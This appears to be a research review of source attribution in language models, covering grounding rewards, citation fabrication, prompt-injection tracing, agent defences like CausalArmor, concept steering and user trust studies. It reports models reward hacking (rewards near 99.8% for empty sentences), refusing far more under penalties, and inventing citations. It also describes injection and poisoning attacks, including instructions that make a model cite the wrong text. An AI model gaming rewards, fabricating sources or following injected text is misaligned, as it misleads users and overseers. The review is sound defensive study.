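The defences led to other shortcuts. With the KL penalty, the model copied no more than before, but it refused more than twice as often and wrote shorter, emptier answers. With the copy penalty, it refused 64.5% of the questions. Under plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B developed a shortcut that needed no copying. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released.", and its reward reached 99.8% while its exact match was 0.5%.

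### Giving credit to each sentence

GRPO also gives every sentence in an answer the same credit. Suppose a model writes one answer with three supported sentences, one of them copied, and another with two supported sentences in its own words and one unsupported sentence. Their rewards are 1 and 2/3, so GRPO makes the first answer more likely, including the copied sentence, and the second less likely, including its two good sentences.

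Pham and colleagues propose authored-sentence credit (ASC), which scores each sentence separately. A sentence gets no credit if it is copied, if the checker accepts it from the question alone, or if the checker gives it a probability p of 0.5 or less of being supported by the passages. Otherwise its credit is

r = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

This rises from 0 at p = 0.5 to 0.58 at p = 0.75 and 1 at p = 1. Training then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers:

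advantage = (r − average credit) / (standard deviation + a small constant)

In the example above, suppose the checker has full confidence in the four good sentences, so each gets a credit of 1. The copied and unsupported sentences get 0. The average credit is 2/3, so training makes the four good sentences more likely (an advantage of about +0.71) and the other two less likely (about −1.41).

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five datasets, three of which they had not used in training. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, ASC reduced the unsupported share of authored sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer by a median of 46%. The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's averages over the five datasets. "Sentence reward" also scores each sentence separately but gives full credit to any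 sentence the checker accepts, even a copied or empty one.

| Training | Unsupported authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

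The other methods also lowered the error rate, by 31–36% at the median. ASC differs in that models trained with it also wrote more supported sentences of their own. Both of ASC's extra tests contributed. Without the copying test, Qwen3.5-9B's copied share rose to 33.3%, and without the test for empty sentences, its error rate on one of the unseen datasets rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

These error rates are based on the judgments of another language model, Gemma-4-31B, which played no part in training. Human annotators found a smaller improvement. They checked one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B's answer to each of 250 questions and found 33.2% unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a relative drop of 25%. Gemma's judgments give a relative drop of 38% for the same model and dataset.

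When the passages didn't contain the answer, the models trained with ASC answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly refused, and Gemma usually rated the refusal better. ASC also treats a close paraphrase as the model's own writing, but the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the originals in 17 of the 20 combinations.

This is better evidence of improved grounding than the pruning experiments provide, because it measures support directly and the gains extended to new datasets. But the gains don't depend on knowing what caused a sentence. The checker only compares the sentence with the passages, so a model that states the Moon's diameter from its weights scores the same as one that took it from passage 1. The test for empty sentences resembles an ablation, since it removes the passages and checks whether support remains, but it measures the checker's response,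 not the answering model's.

SelfCite's reward measures how much the model depends on its sources, but it trains the model to choose citations and barely changed the accuracy of the answers. The missing experiment would train two models on the same questions. The first would be rewarded for sentences that the sources support. The second would be rewarded only if removing the supporting passage also made the sentence less likely. If the second model's answers were better supported, the improvement could be attributed to causal attribution.

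### Asking for citations without supplying documents

Asking a model for its sources might make it more careful about what it writes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested what happens when the model has no documents to cite. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then tested 12 versions of open models, taken from three model series at four stages each, from basic pretraining to the final release. Each version wasaskedthe same 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had obscure ones, and a third had no real source.

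Each model answered every question under four prompts: a neutral one, one that asked for at least two citations, one that said uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and one that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. A program looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web search checked the doubtful ones. A response counted as fabricated if it contained any false citation.

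Asking for citations raised the estimated share of fabricated responses from 34.2% to 73.7% among models with any training after pretraining, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% among models that were only pretrained. The two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. Longer answers did not explain the rise, because the share was 28.4 points higher when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked only for a longer answer.

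These figures include a correction made after Naboulsi found that the database check had accepted some false citations. Under the original plan, the rise was from 31.7% to 57.2%, and the gap over the length prompt was 12.6 points. With three more models, the difference between the two groups was 41.5 points, but one of the three, the pretrained Qwen2.5-72B, also fabricated more when asked for citations.

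The pretrained models seldom cited anything, so their low fabrication rates aren't evidence that their citations were more reliable. The pretrained OLMo-2 included a citation in 5.3% of its responses, compared with 76.3% for its final version. On questions with obscure sources, the share of fabricated responses rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% at the final stage.

With 12 models and again with 15, fabrication did not rise most steeply on those obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. Naboulsi had predicted that it would. Such a rise would have suggested that models had learned to invent sources especially in such cases.

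Naboulsi tested whether a reward that doesn't check if cited works exist could encourage fabrication, by training a simple scoring program on surface features of citations. The program scored the final model's response higher than the pretrained model's in 85.8% of pairs, but in only 51.6% of pairs where both responses had the same number of citations, so it was mostly rewarding the number of citations.

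The study doesn't show that such a reward caused the fabrication. Most of the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they could not supply. A response with more citations also has more chances to include a false one.

The absolute rates are uncertain too. Measured against one person's labels, the language model that judged the citations caught 78% of the fabrications and was right about 78% of the cases it flagged. The study covers open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and its results may not apply to the strongest current models or to assistants that search before answering.

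Even so, the results show that asking for citations does not ground an answer when the model has nothing to read. They also suggest that developers should reward a citation only if the cited work exists and supports the statement. Khan and Bhuyan found no sign that rewarding only correct answers improves citations.

### When the source is false or misread

Checking whether a source supports a statement can reveal that the model misread the source. In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that Linux serves as a free alternative to proprietary software such as the Qt toolkit. But the source passage says that an early desktop environment for Linux used the toolkit, which had a proprietary licence. A reader could use causal attribution to find that passage, then notice the mistake by comparing the passage with the model's statement. The attribution alone would not reveal the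 mistake, because it would correctly identify the passage as the source of the statement.

A false source is harder to deal with, because the statement and the passage agree. If the assistant takes the Moon's diameter from passage 3, it gives the wrong figure, "2,159 kilometres". Checking the answer against the passage confirms the figure, and answering again from that passage alone repeats it. The answer counts as a success under a reward for supported sentences, and also under ASC if the model paraphrases the sentence. Pham and colleagues note that a copied sentence is only as reliable as its source, and the same is true of an accurate paraphrase.

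A model that has learned the Moon's diameter could ignore passage 3 and give the right figure, but training a model to write only what its passages support may lead it to repeat the error. To catch the error, someone has to compare passage 3 with passage 1 or an outside reference and decide which is right. Attribution helps by showing which passage to check.

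## Does attribution make a model easier to control?

Control means producing an intended change in a model's behaviour with few side effects. The argument for using attribution to control a model is that an operator can use a faithful attribution to predict what will happen when someone changes the factor it identifies. The operator can then compare the predicted effects of several changes and make the one most likely to give the desired result.

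### Predictions hold only for the changes someone has tested

Madsen and colleagues define an attribution as faithful only for a stated family of interventions, such as masking tokens or changing a concept's strength within the range seen in training. This limits the argument, because scores that predict the effects of one kind of change well may predict the effects of another badly.

Suppose the assistant that mistakes the Moon's distance for its diameter answers "384,400 kilometres" with probability 0.70, and that deleting passage 2, which gives the distance, lowers this probability to 0.05. A good deletion score predicts the drop of 0.65, but not which answers gain the lost probability. The model might use passage 1 and give the correct figure, or use passage 3 and give 2,159.

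The score also doesn't predict what happens if the operator rewords passage 2 to make clear that the figure is a distance. Rewording may be the better repair, because deleting the passage removes the evidence needed when the next user asks how far away the Moon is. An attribution computed for one answer can't show how a change would affect other answers, so the operator has to run the model again.

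### Finding the passage behind a bad answer

Assistants that read outside text are open to two kinds of attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document or web page. In knowledge corruption, an attacker plants false statements in the collection that the assistant searches. If either attack works, the planted text caused the answer, so a causal method should find it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on injected instructions, some written by hand and others produced by an optimization program. ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The researchers suggest having a person inspect the highest-scoring sources.

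Repeated falsehoods are harder to find. Wang and colleagues, who developed TracLLM, used an attack that planted five false texts for each question in databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Llama 3.1 8B received 50 search results per question. The table shows the share of planted texts that each method found.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
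| Gradient | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 32.5 |
| Asking the model to cite | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Shapley, sampled | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 179.5 |
| Each text alone | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 144.2 |

Even TracLLM missed 11% to 21% of the planted texts. One planted text is usually enough to produce the wrong answer, so an operator who deletes everything on TracLLM's list may still get it. The figures don't measure how often deleting the texts the methods found corrected the answer.

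Asking the model for citations worked fairly well here but failed on injected instructions. Only 21–25% of the passages it cited contained the instruction, compared with 94–98% of those TracLLM listed. Wang and colleagues also point out that an attacker can write an instruction that makes the model cite the wrong text. An operator investigating an attack therefore has good reason to prefer an outside measurement to the model's own citations.

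A plain text search might do as well in many of these cases, since the standard injected instruction contained the wrong answer word for word. Causal methods have a clearer advantage when the cause and the output look different. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, one passage contains an instruction to print Bob's favourite phrase and another contains the phrase. A search for the output would find only the second passage, while TracLLM can find both.

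A bad output can also come from text that wasn't meant as an attack. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, based on a joke in a Reddit comment. Wang and colleagues report that TracLLM can identify such comments.

In all these cases, someone has to notice the bad answer before tracing it. *AttnTrace* (2025), which presents another tracing method, lists four ways a bad answer can come to light: a developer finds it in testing, a user reports it, a fact-checking system flags it, or a separate defence detects the attack. A high attribution score alone doesn't show that an answer is bad, because the evidence behind a correct answer also scores high.

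Other tools rely less on causal scores. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents RAGOrigin, which combines a text's influence on the answer with its search ranking and its similarity in meaning, so RAGOrigin's success can't be credited to causal attribution alone. *PromptLocate* (2025) locates injected instructions without access to the model that wrote the answer. All the attribution methods it was compared with need that access.

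### Guarding an assistant that can act

Tracing an attack afterwards is too late if the assistant has already sent money or deleted a file. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that runs just before such an action. It computes a leave-one-out score for the user's request and for each piece of outside text, such as a search result. It then divides each score by the number of tokens in the action to get that text's support for the action.

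The defence flags an outside text S if

support of S > support of the user's request − τ

With τ = 0, the defence flags any text that supports the action more than the request does. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay Alice. If the request's support for that payment is 0.8 and a tool output's support is 0.3, the payment goes ahead. If the tool's output contains a hidden instruction to pay someone else, the request's support for paying that person might be 0.05 and the output's 1.2, so the defence flags the output.

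A second model then removes instructions from the flagged text but is meant to keep the facts. The program also blanks out the reasoning the assistant wrote after reading the text, since that reasoning may repeat the attacker's aim. The assistant then chooses its action again.

Kim and colleagues report that almost none of the simulated attacks in AgentDojo and DoomArena succeeded, and that the assistant stayed about as useful and fast as an unprotected one. Defences that clean all outside text were similarly secure but made the assistant slower or less useful. In this comparison, attribution helped mainly by showing when cleaning was needed.

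Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the risk:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × m × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps and m is the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the assistant prefers the authorized action when it sees no outside text, and γ measures how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With 10 steps, 5 harmful actions and β + γ = 8, the risk is at most 1.7%. But the proof assumes that the cleaned text favours the authorized action, so it doesn't show that the attribution scores find the right text to clean.

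### Influence and permission

When a user asks an assistant to pay Alice, the assistant may have to look up her account number. That number has to influence the payment, even though only the user chose the recipient. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores like CausalArmor's can distinguish this ordinary dependence from an attack.

They built 24 cases, each with two authorized versions. The user supplied a required value, such as the account number, in one version, and a legitimate tool supplied it in the other. The action, its effect and the user's permission stayed the same. Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, whether Llama or Gemma computed the scores.

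Ahad and colleagues then changed the action itself, for example so that it paid someone the user had not named. This also made the scores look more like those of an attack, but by less on average than the harmless change had. Every cutoff that avoided false alarms missed most of the unauthorized actions.

These scores may be faithful, since the account number did come from the tool. But they measure influence, and treating them as a judgment about permission leads to the wrong repair even when the attribution is accurate.

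Looking up a value is common in ordinary work. In a separate set of 29 harmless decisions, the user's request supported the decision more than outside text did in 75.0% of cases where the user supplied the value, but in only 16.7% of cases where the assistant had to look it up. At τ = 0, CausalArmor would probably flag most of the lookups. That might do little harm, because cleaning is supposed to leave an account number intact. Ahad and colleagues had to reconstruct the scores from the published description, and their 24 cases test only the scores, not the cleaning.

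*AttriGuard* (2026) defines a suspicious action as one that needs influence from outside text "beyond what is warranted" by the user's task. This definition allows for Alice's account number, but a program still has to decide what the task warrants. When Ahad and colleagues tested the defence on their matched cases, it blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The defence automatically allowed 57.5% of unauthorized actions and 29.2% of authorized ones before its later check, which blocked a larger share of the remaining unauthorized actions than of the remaining authorized ones.

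AttriGuard did better when an assistant carried out 14 complete tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 2.9% of runs with AttriGuard and 24.3% without it. Attribution can therefore help stop attacks, but a guard also needs a rule for what each source may decide. Some systems enforce such rules without an influence score, by tying each action to the user's permission.

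### Adding a concept to the model's internal state

Steerling-8B offers another means of control. Its concept layer already has a vector, K_c, for each named concept c. To steer the model towards a concept, a program scales this vector to length 1, which gives the direction e_c. It then adds a multiple of e_c to the internal state h at every position that the model has yet to fill in:

h ← h + γ e_c

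The same value of γ affects some concepts more than others, so Madsen and colleagues calibrate it. They choose a target τ (unrelated to CausalArmor's cutoff) for the largest rise in any token's logit:

γ = τ / max_y (e_c · W_y)

Suppose one unit of the direction for "units of length" raises the logit of "kilometres" by 2 and that of "metres" by 1.5, and lowers that of "cheese" by 0.5. If no token rises more than "kilometres", a target of 4 gives γ = 2. The three logits should then change by +4, +3 and −1. A concept whose largest effect is 0.5 per unit would need γ = 8.

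These predictions would be exact if the program added the direction once, just before the final linear step. But it adds the direction at every layer from a chosen one onwards, and each later layer transforms what it receives. The final change may be larger or smaller than predicted, or different in kind, so it has to be measured. Madsen and colleagues' description of steering as a "closed-form edit" of a concept's contribution fits a change at the last step, but not the method they tested.

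Suppressing a concept requires more care. If a_v is the amount by which the direction raises token v, subtracting s × a_v from each logit lowers the words that belong to the concept. But a_v is negative for some words, and subtracting a negative number raises them. When the program suppressed a concept for academic publishing in this way, it promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore use

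ℓ_v ← ℓ_v − s × max(0, a_v)

which leaves those words' logits alone. With s = 1, a word with a_v = 2 falls by 2, and a word with a_v = −1.5 stays where it was.

However, the correction removes the side effect from only one of the two steps in their full method. The other step subtracts the direction in the earlier layers, where no such limit applies, so it can still promote the unrelated words.

### How well steering worked

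To measure steering, Madsen and colleagues chose 72 concepts at random and had Steerling write 128 tokens from a fixed prompt. They compared steering with no intervention and with prompting, which placed the concept's name and description before the prompt. A separate language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, rated each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency and coherence. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

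overall = 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

This penalizes a method that does well on one scale and badly on the other.

| Version of the model | Method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | none | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining | prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining | steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After a short second phase without steering practice | steering | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
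| After a short second phase with steering practice | steering | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| After the full second phase | steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but text quality was 39% lower. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model was never trained with an added direction. By their own standard, steering was an invalid intervention at that stage, even though the concept layer could already split every logit exactly.

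They responded by training the model directly on steering. In four short phases, a program added a concept's direction at positions where the text expressed that concept. One objective rewarded the concept layer for detecting the added concept, and another rewarded the model for giving more probability to words typical of it.

The two short runs show that this practice raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139 but barely changed the concept score. Most of the rise in the concept score came from the rest of the second phase. Scores on five ordinary benchmarks rose or fell by at most 1.6 percentage points.

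The full run ended with lower quality than the short run with steering practice. Steering made up only about 1% of the full run's training, all near the start, so some of the benefit may have worn off. The two runs also used different mixes of text. The later instruction training left out the steering objectives, and Madsen and colleagues report steering scores only for the versions before that training.

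The overall score can hide uneven results. If one text expresses the concept perfectly but is unreadable, and another is fluent but off the subject, both averages and the overall score are 1, although neither text is useful. Calculating the harmonic mean for each text before averaging avoids this. On that measure, steering scored 0.843 after pretraining and 0.963 after the full second phase.

The Mistral model used as the judge also wrote the tags from which Guide Labs built its list of concepts, so it may recognise those concepts more readily than a person would. The judge's two ratings don't cover side effects such as false statements or changes to unrelated answers.

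### The developer's audit of harmful answers

In *Alignment Without Retraining*, Guide Labs describes a two-stage procedure for correcting a model. In the audit stage, an operator looks up which concepts contributed to a harmful answer and which training texts resemble it. The examples include answers about weapons and self-harm, shown with similar passages from web guides and forums. In the repair stage, the operator suppresses those concepts or overrides them with the pattern of concepts behind a chosen reply, such as "I cannot help with that."

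Guide Labs tested the repair on harmful requests from WildGuard, a public dataset. The share of requests that produced a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs writes that this beats training on 10,000 corrective examples, but that training was on a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, not Steerling. The difference may come from the models rather than the methods.

The post reports no test on harmless requests, so the fall in the harmful-answer rate to 29% doesn't show that the repair had few side effects. A model that refused every request would have a rate of 0%. Copying the concepts of a refusal doesn't use the audit, since the operator can do it without knowing what caused the harmful answer. Guide Labs doesn't separate the effects of copying and suppression, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from attribution.

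### When training rewards good explanations

One objection to the whole approach is that training a model to produce convincing labels may give it labels that look right but do not determine its outputs. An operator who trusted those labels would edit the wrong thing.

Madsen and colleagues give three replies. First, the model uses the concepts to calculate every logit, so their contributions are exact. Second, training includes measures against concept leakage, in which a variable carries information that its label doesn't describe. Third, users can see from the reported residual how much of a prediction the concepts don't explain.

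Exact contributions address less of the objection than they seem to, because the residual makes any split add up. With the residual, the model produces the same logits as it would if the concept layer passed the hidden state through unchanged. The network could therefore compute an answer without using the concepts, and the layer would still divide the result among them.

Randomly dropping the residual during training puts some pressure on the model to use the concepts. The residual was dropped 10% of the time in pretraining and 30% of the time later, and whenever it was dropped, the model had to predict from the concepts alone. But these include unnamed concepts, which can carry information that no label describes.

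The main measure against leakage is to replace the model's own estimates of the named concepts with the labels from the training data. A replaced estimate can't carry extra information. The program did this every time at first, and half the time by halfway through pretraining. In an experiment with a smaller model, completely phasing out the replacement lowered the score for how well concepts matched their typical words from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5.

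For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs gradually removed the replacement during the second phase and left it off during instruction training, because no labels are available when people use the model. The matching score stayed at about 3.8. The stable score is reassuring about the words each concept promotes, but it doesn't measure what else a concept's strength may encode.

The steering results show that the concept directions affect the output, but not that the model relied on a concept for a particular answer. Adding enough of any direction that points towards words about sport will produce more words about sport. A better test would weaken the concept with the largest reported contribution to an answer, and then separately weaken one that promotes similar words but had a small contribution. If the labels describe what drives the answer, weakening the first concept should have more effect. Checking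 for unrelated changes, such as a shift in gender after weakening "sports", would help to detect leakage.

### Prompting and ordinary steering vectors

Attribution is worth the effort only if simpler methods of control do worse. In the one direct comparison that Madsen and colleagues report, prompting the pretrained model scored higher overall than steering it, 1.156 against 1.020. After a second phase of training, steering reached 1.148, still slightly below prompting's earlier score, but they don't report how prompting performed on that model. Prompting may have improved too, because the second phase included examples of people giving instructions.

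The comparison favours steering for expressing a concept as strongly as possible, but prompting if the text also has to read well. Steering might be more useful where users can override written instructions, but the benchmark did not test that.

Ordinary models can also be steered without prompts. Madsen and colleagues cite several methods for doing this, although they write at one point that it "is not possible in other existing models". A common method is to run the model on examples with and without a behaviour and use the difference between its internal states as a steering vector. They argue that such a vector is only an estimate, which changes with the examples, whereas Steerling's concept directions are part of the model.

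That advantage is clearest at the concept layer, where the model uses the directions. Steering adds them in earlier layers, which may represent the same concept differently. A vector taken from an earlier layer might suit that layer better, even though it is an estimate. Madsen and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include such vectors, so it can't show whether they work better.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether attribution helps an operator choose what to change, because the researchers picked the concepts at random. A test of that would start with bad answers and compare four repairs: weakening the concept with the largest contribution, weakening one that a person guessed from reading the answer, applying an ordinary steering vector, and rewording the prompt. Attribution would have improved control if the first repair gave better answers than the others and disturbed fewer of the answers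 that were already good.

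## Do sources help people trust the right answers?

Most people will use attribution only to decide whether to believe a sentence with a link beside it. Developers often present sources as a way to earn trust, but trust is useful only when the answer is correct. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is accepting or rejecting what it produces. Sources help if people accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. If people accept more of both, the sources have mostly made the assistant more persuasive.

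### Citations raise trust even when they are bad

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. A program found these by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer, so the pages had no part in producing it. For some participants, the program instead cited random pages from other people's questions.

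Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases were less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the difference between one citation and five was not significant. After adjustment for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. The 0.13 gain could easily be due to chance, though Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust.

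The gap between relevant and random citations may also be due to chance. Citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants saw the web address only if they hovered over the number, which they did for 193 of 1,976 cited answers. With about one in ten answers checked, ratings of the checked answers would have to fall by about 2.7 points to lower the overall average by 0.27. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers.

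*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence about bad citations. The study tested 4,927 people representative of US adults, who read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some participants saw reference links, which were either valid or invalid (broken or invented). Links significantly increased trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and valid links did no better than invalid ones. When the questions were analyzed separately, the increase in trust was significant for three of the nine.

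### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Unlike the two experiments above, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared right answers with wrong ones, in a preregistered study of 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering each question, they read a response from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The response included three links, a paragraph of explanation, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

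| Response | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, people agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The 6-point rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. Explanations without sources raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

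Even with sources, participants followed the AI on 68% of its wrong answers. They were also more confident in their final answers to those questions with sources (5.43 out of 7) than without (4.92). Their ratings of the responses were a poor guide to accuracy. For answers that included an explanation, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 when the AI was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found a similar benefit for claims about data. Each citation opened a small window showing the steps and results of the analysis behind a claim. In one experiment, participants rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with either no explanation or the program code.

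### How often people open a source

Links can help people catch a wrong answer only if they read the linked sources. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and participants opened at least one link in only 26% of the responses that had links. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. More careful people may click more, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

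Being watched seems to matter. In a preliminary study, where 16 people talked through their thinking while using ChatGPT, the click rate was 64%.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants but didn't mention the references. The students used references most often with ChatGPT, where they hovered over them about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for assistants with poorer references.

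Interface design may help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which people often ignored links to outside pages but engaged more with evidence shown in place, for example under a dropdown button.

### Does finer attribution make checking faster?

Slobodkin and colleagues, whose method selects short spans of text before writing, timed annotators checking a text against either those spans or whole cited documents. They did not measure whether the annotators' judgments were right.

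Two other studies measured both. *HoT* (2025) presents a prompt that makes a model highlight key facts in the question and the matching phrases in its answer. In its user study, 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with or without the highlights.

Irons and colleagues had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group got the full article, another got three paragraphs chosen by keyword search, and another got an explanation written by a language model.

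| Study | Change | Seconds per check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slobodkin and colleagues, summaries | whole documents to short spans | 47 → 22 | not measured | not measured |
| Slobodkin and colleagues, question answering | whole documents to short spans | 59 → 35 | not measured | not measured |
| *HoT* | no highlights to highlights | 62 → 47 | 79% → 84% | 72% → 55% |
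| Irons and colleagues | full article to three paragraphs | 46 → 33 | 91% → 84% | 74% → 81% |
| Irons and colleagues | full article to AI explanation | 46 → 25 | 91% → 98% | 74% → 40% |

The percentages for Irons and colleagues are estimates, calculated from each group's overall accuracy and the share of answers it accepted.

All the changes saved time, but highlights and AI explanations made people miss more errors. Based on the unrounded figures, highlights improve overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the model's answers are right, and even then people would miss more errors.

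The explanations in the study by Irons and colleagues were biased in favor of the answers, because the researchers told the language model to justify each one. They told participants, however, that a different AI would say whether it thought the answer was correct. Explanations that gave the case for and against each answer might do less harm.

The three paragraphs helped people work faster with no significant loss of overall accuracy. For answers that combined information from several parts of an article, accuracy was somewhat higher with the full text, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) draws a useful distinction here between features that make checking easier and features that make an answer look more authoritative. A passage mainly makes checking easier, because the reader still has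 to compare it with the answer, while an explanation that argues for the answer does more to make it look authoritative.

To reduce the reading further, *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets a reader highlight any part of an answer. A program rewrites the highlighted words as a statement that makes sense on its own, so "They deserve to know what they are eating" becomes a statement about consumers. The program then searches the sources for the spans that support the statement.

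For summaries written without citations, selecting spans from the documents reduced the text to read from about 1,700 words to 32, not counting common words such as "the". But the spans often left out necessary evidence. In a small manual check, the full documents supported 91.5% of the highlighted facts, while the selected spans supported only 39.0%. For answers to questions, the figures were 90.9% and 59.5%. GPT-4o supplied the facts to highlight, so the study did not test human speed, accuracy or preference.

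In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) report a user study of MExGen, a method that scores parts of the context by deleting them. The study measured preference and perceived faithfulness. The researchers showed 88 machine-learning practitioners pairs of highlighted news articles and asked which highlighting better explained how a model had written its summary. One highlighting was based on how much each deletion changed the probability of the original summary, and the other only on how similar the new summary was to the original.

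The practitioners judged the similarity version more faithful by 57% to 35%, and preferred it by 64% to 31%. The researchers still recommend the probability version when probabilities are available, because it did well in automated deletion tests however they measured the change in output. Participants also significantly preferred one scoring algorithm to another that performed almost identically in those tests. Even people who work with language models can't reliably judge an attribution's faithfulness by looking at it.

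### What readers would find in deployed assistants

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were all real and mostly accurate. Recent audits suggest that real assistants now seldom invent sources but often misuse them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026) found that 1–2% of citations were hallucinated, both in records of real use and in controlled tests. Some of the hallucinated citations were ones the assistants had selected from search results.

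*Verified Misguidance* (2026), an audit from May, used a broader definition of error, counting a citation as faulty if the answer distorted the source or the source was unsuitable for the subject. In the search assistants it tested, 30.6% of citations distorted their sources and 27.1% pointed to unsuitable ones. Up to 90% of users would see at least one faulty citation in a response. Most of the variation in quality was between providers, which suggests, according to the paper, that the choice of search system matters more than the choice of language model.

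A working link is therefore weak evidence of a good citation. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested agents that write research reports. Only 1 of 2,159 links from GPT-5.4 failed, compared with 19.2% of those from Llama 4 Maverick. Some links failed because of paywalls or blocked access, so a failed link doesn't necessarily mean the model invented the page.

Ouyang and Narechania examined the quality of the sources. In July 2025 they put 30 questions to nine assistants and gave each of the resulting 1,517 references five scores from 1 to 4, for how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was. Missing or inaccessible pages got the lowest score for relevance and accuracy. ChatGPT and Claude averaged 15.48 out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS had the lowest average, 11.65. The scores don't measure whether a page supports the assistant's statement. The models, which included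 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

### Checking a fact and diagnosing a model

The sources that helped people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues played no part in generating the answers. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers added links from a different assistant, Perplexity. Irons and colleagues used a keyword search to find the paragraphs they gave participants. Someone checking a fact needs a reliable, relevant text, whether or not the model used it. A post-rationalized citation can therefore be as useful to a reader as a faithful one.

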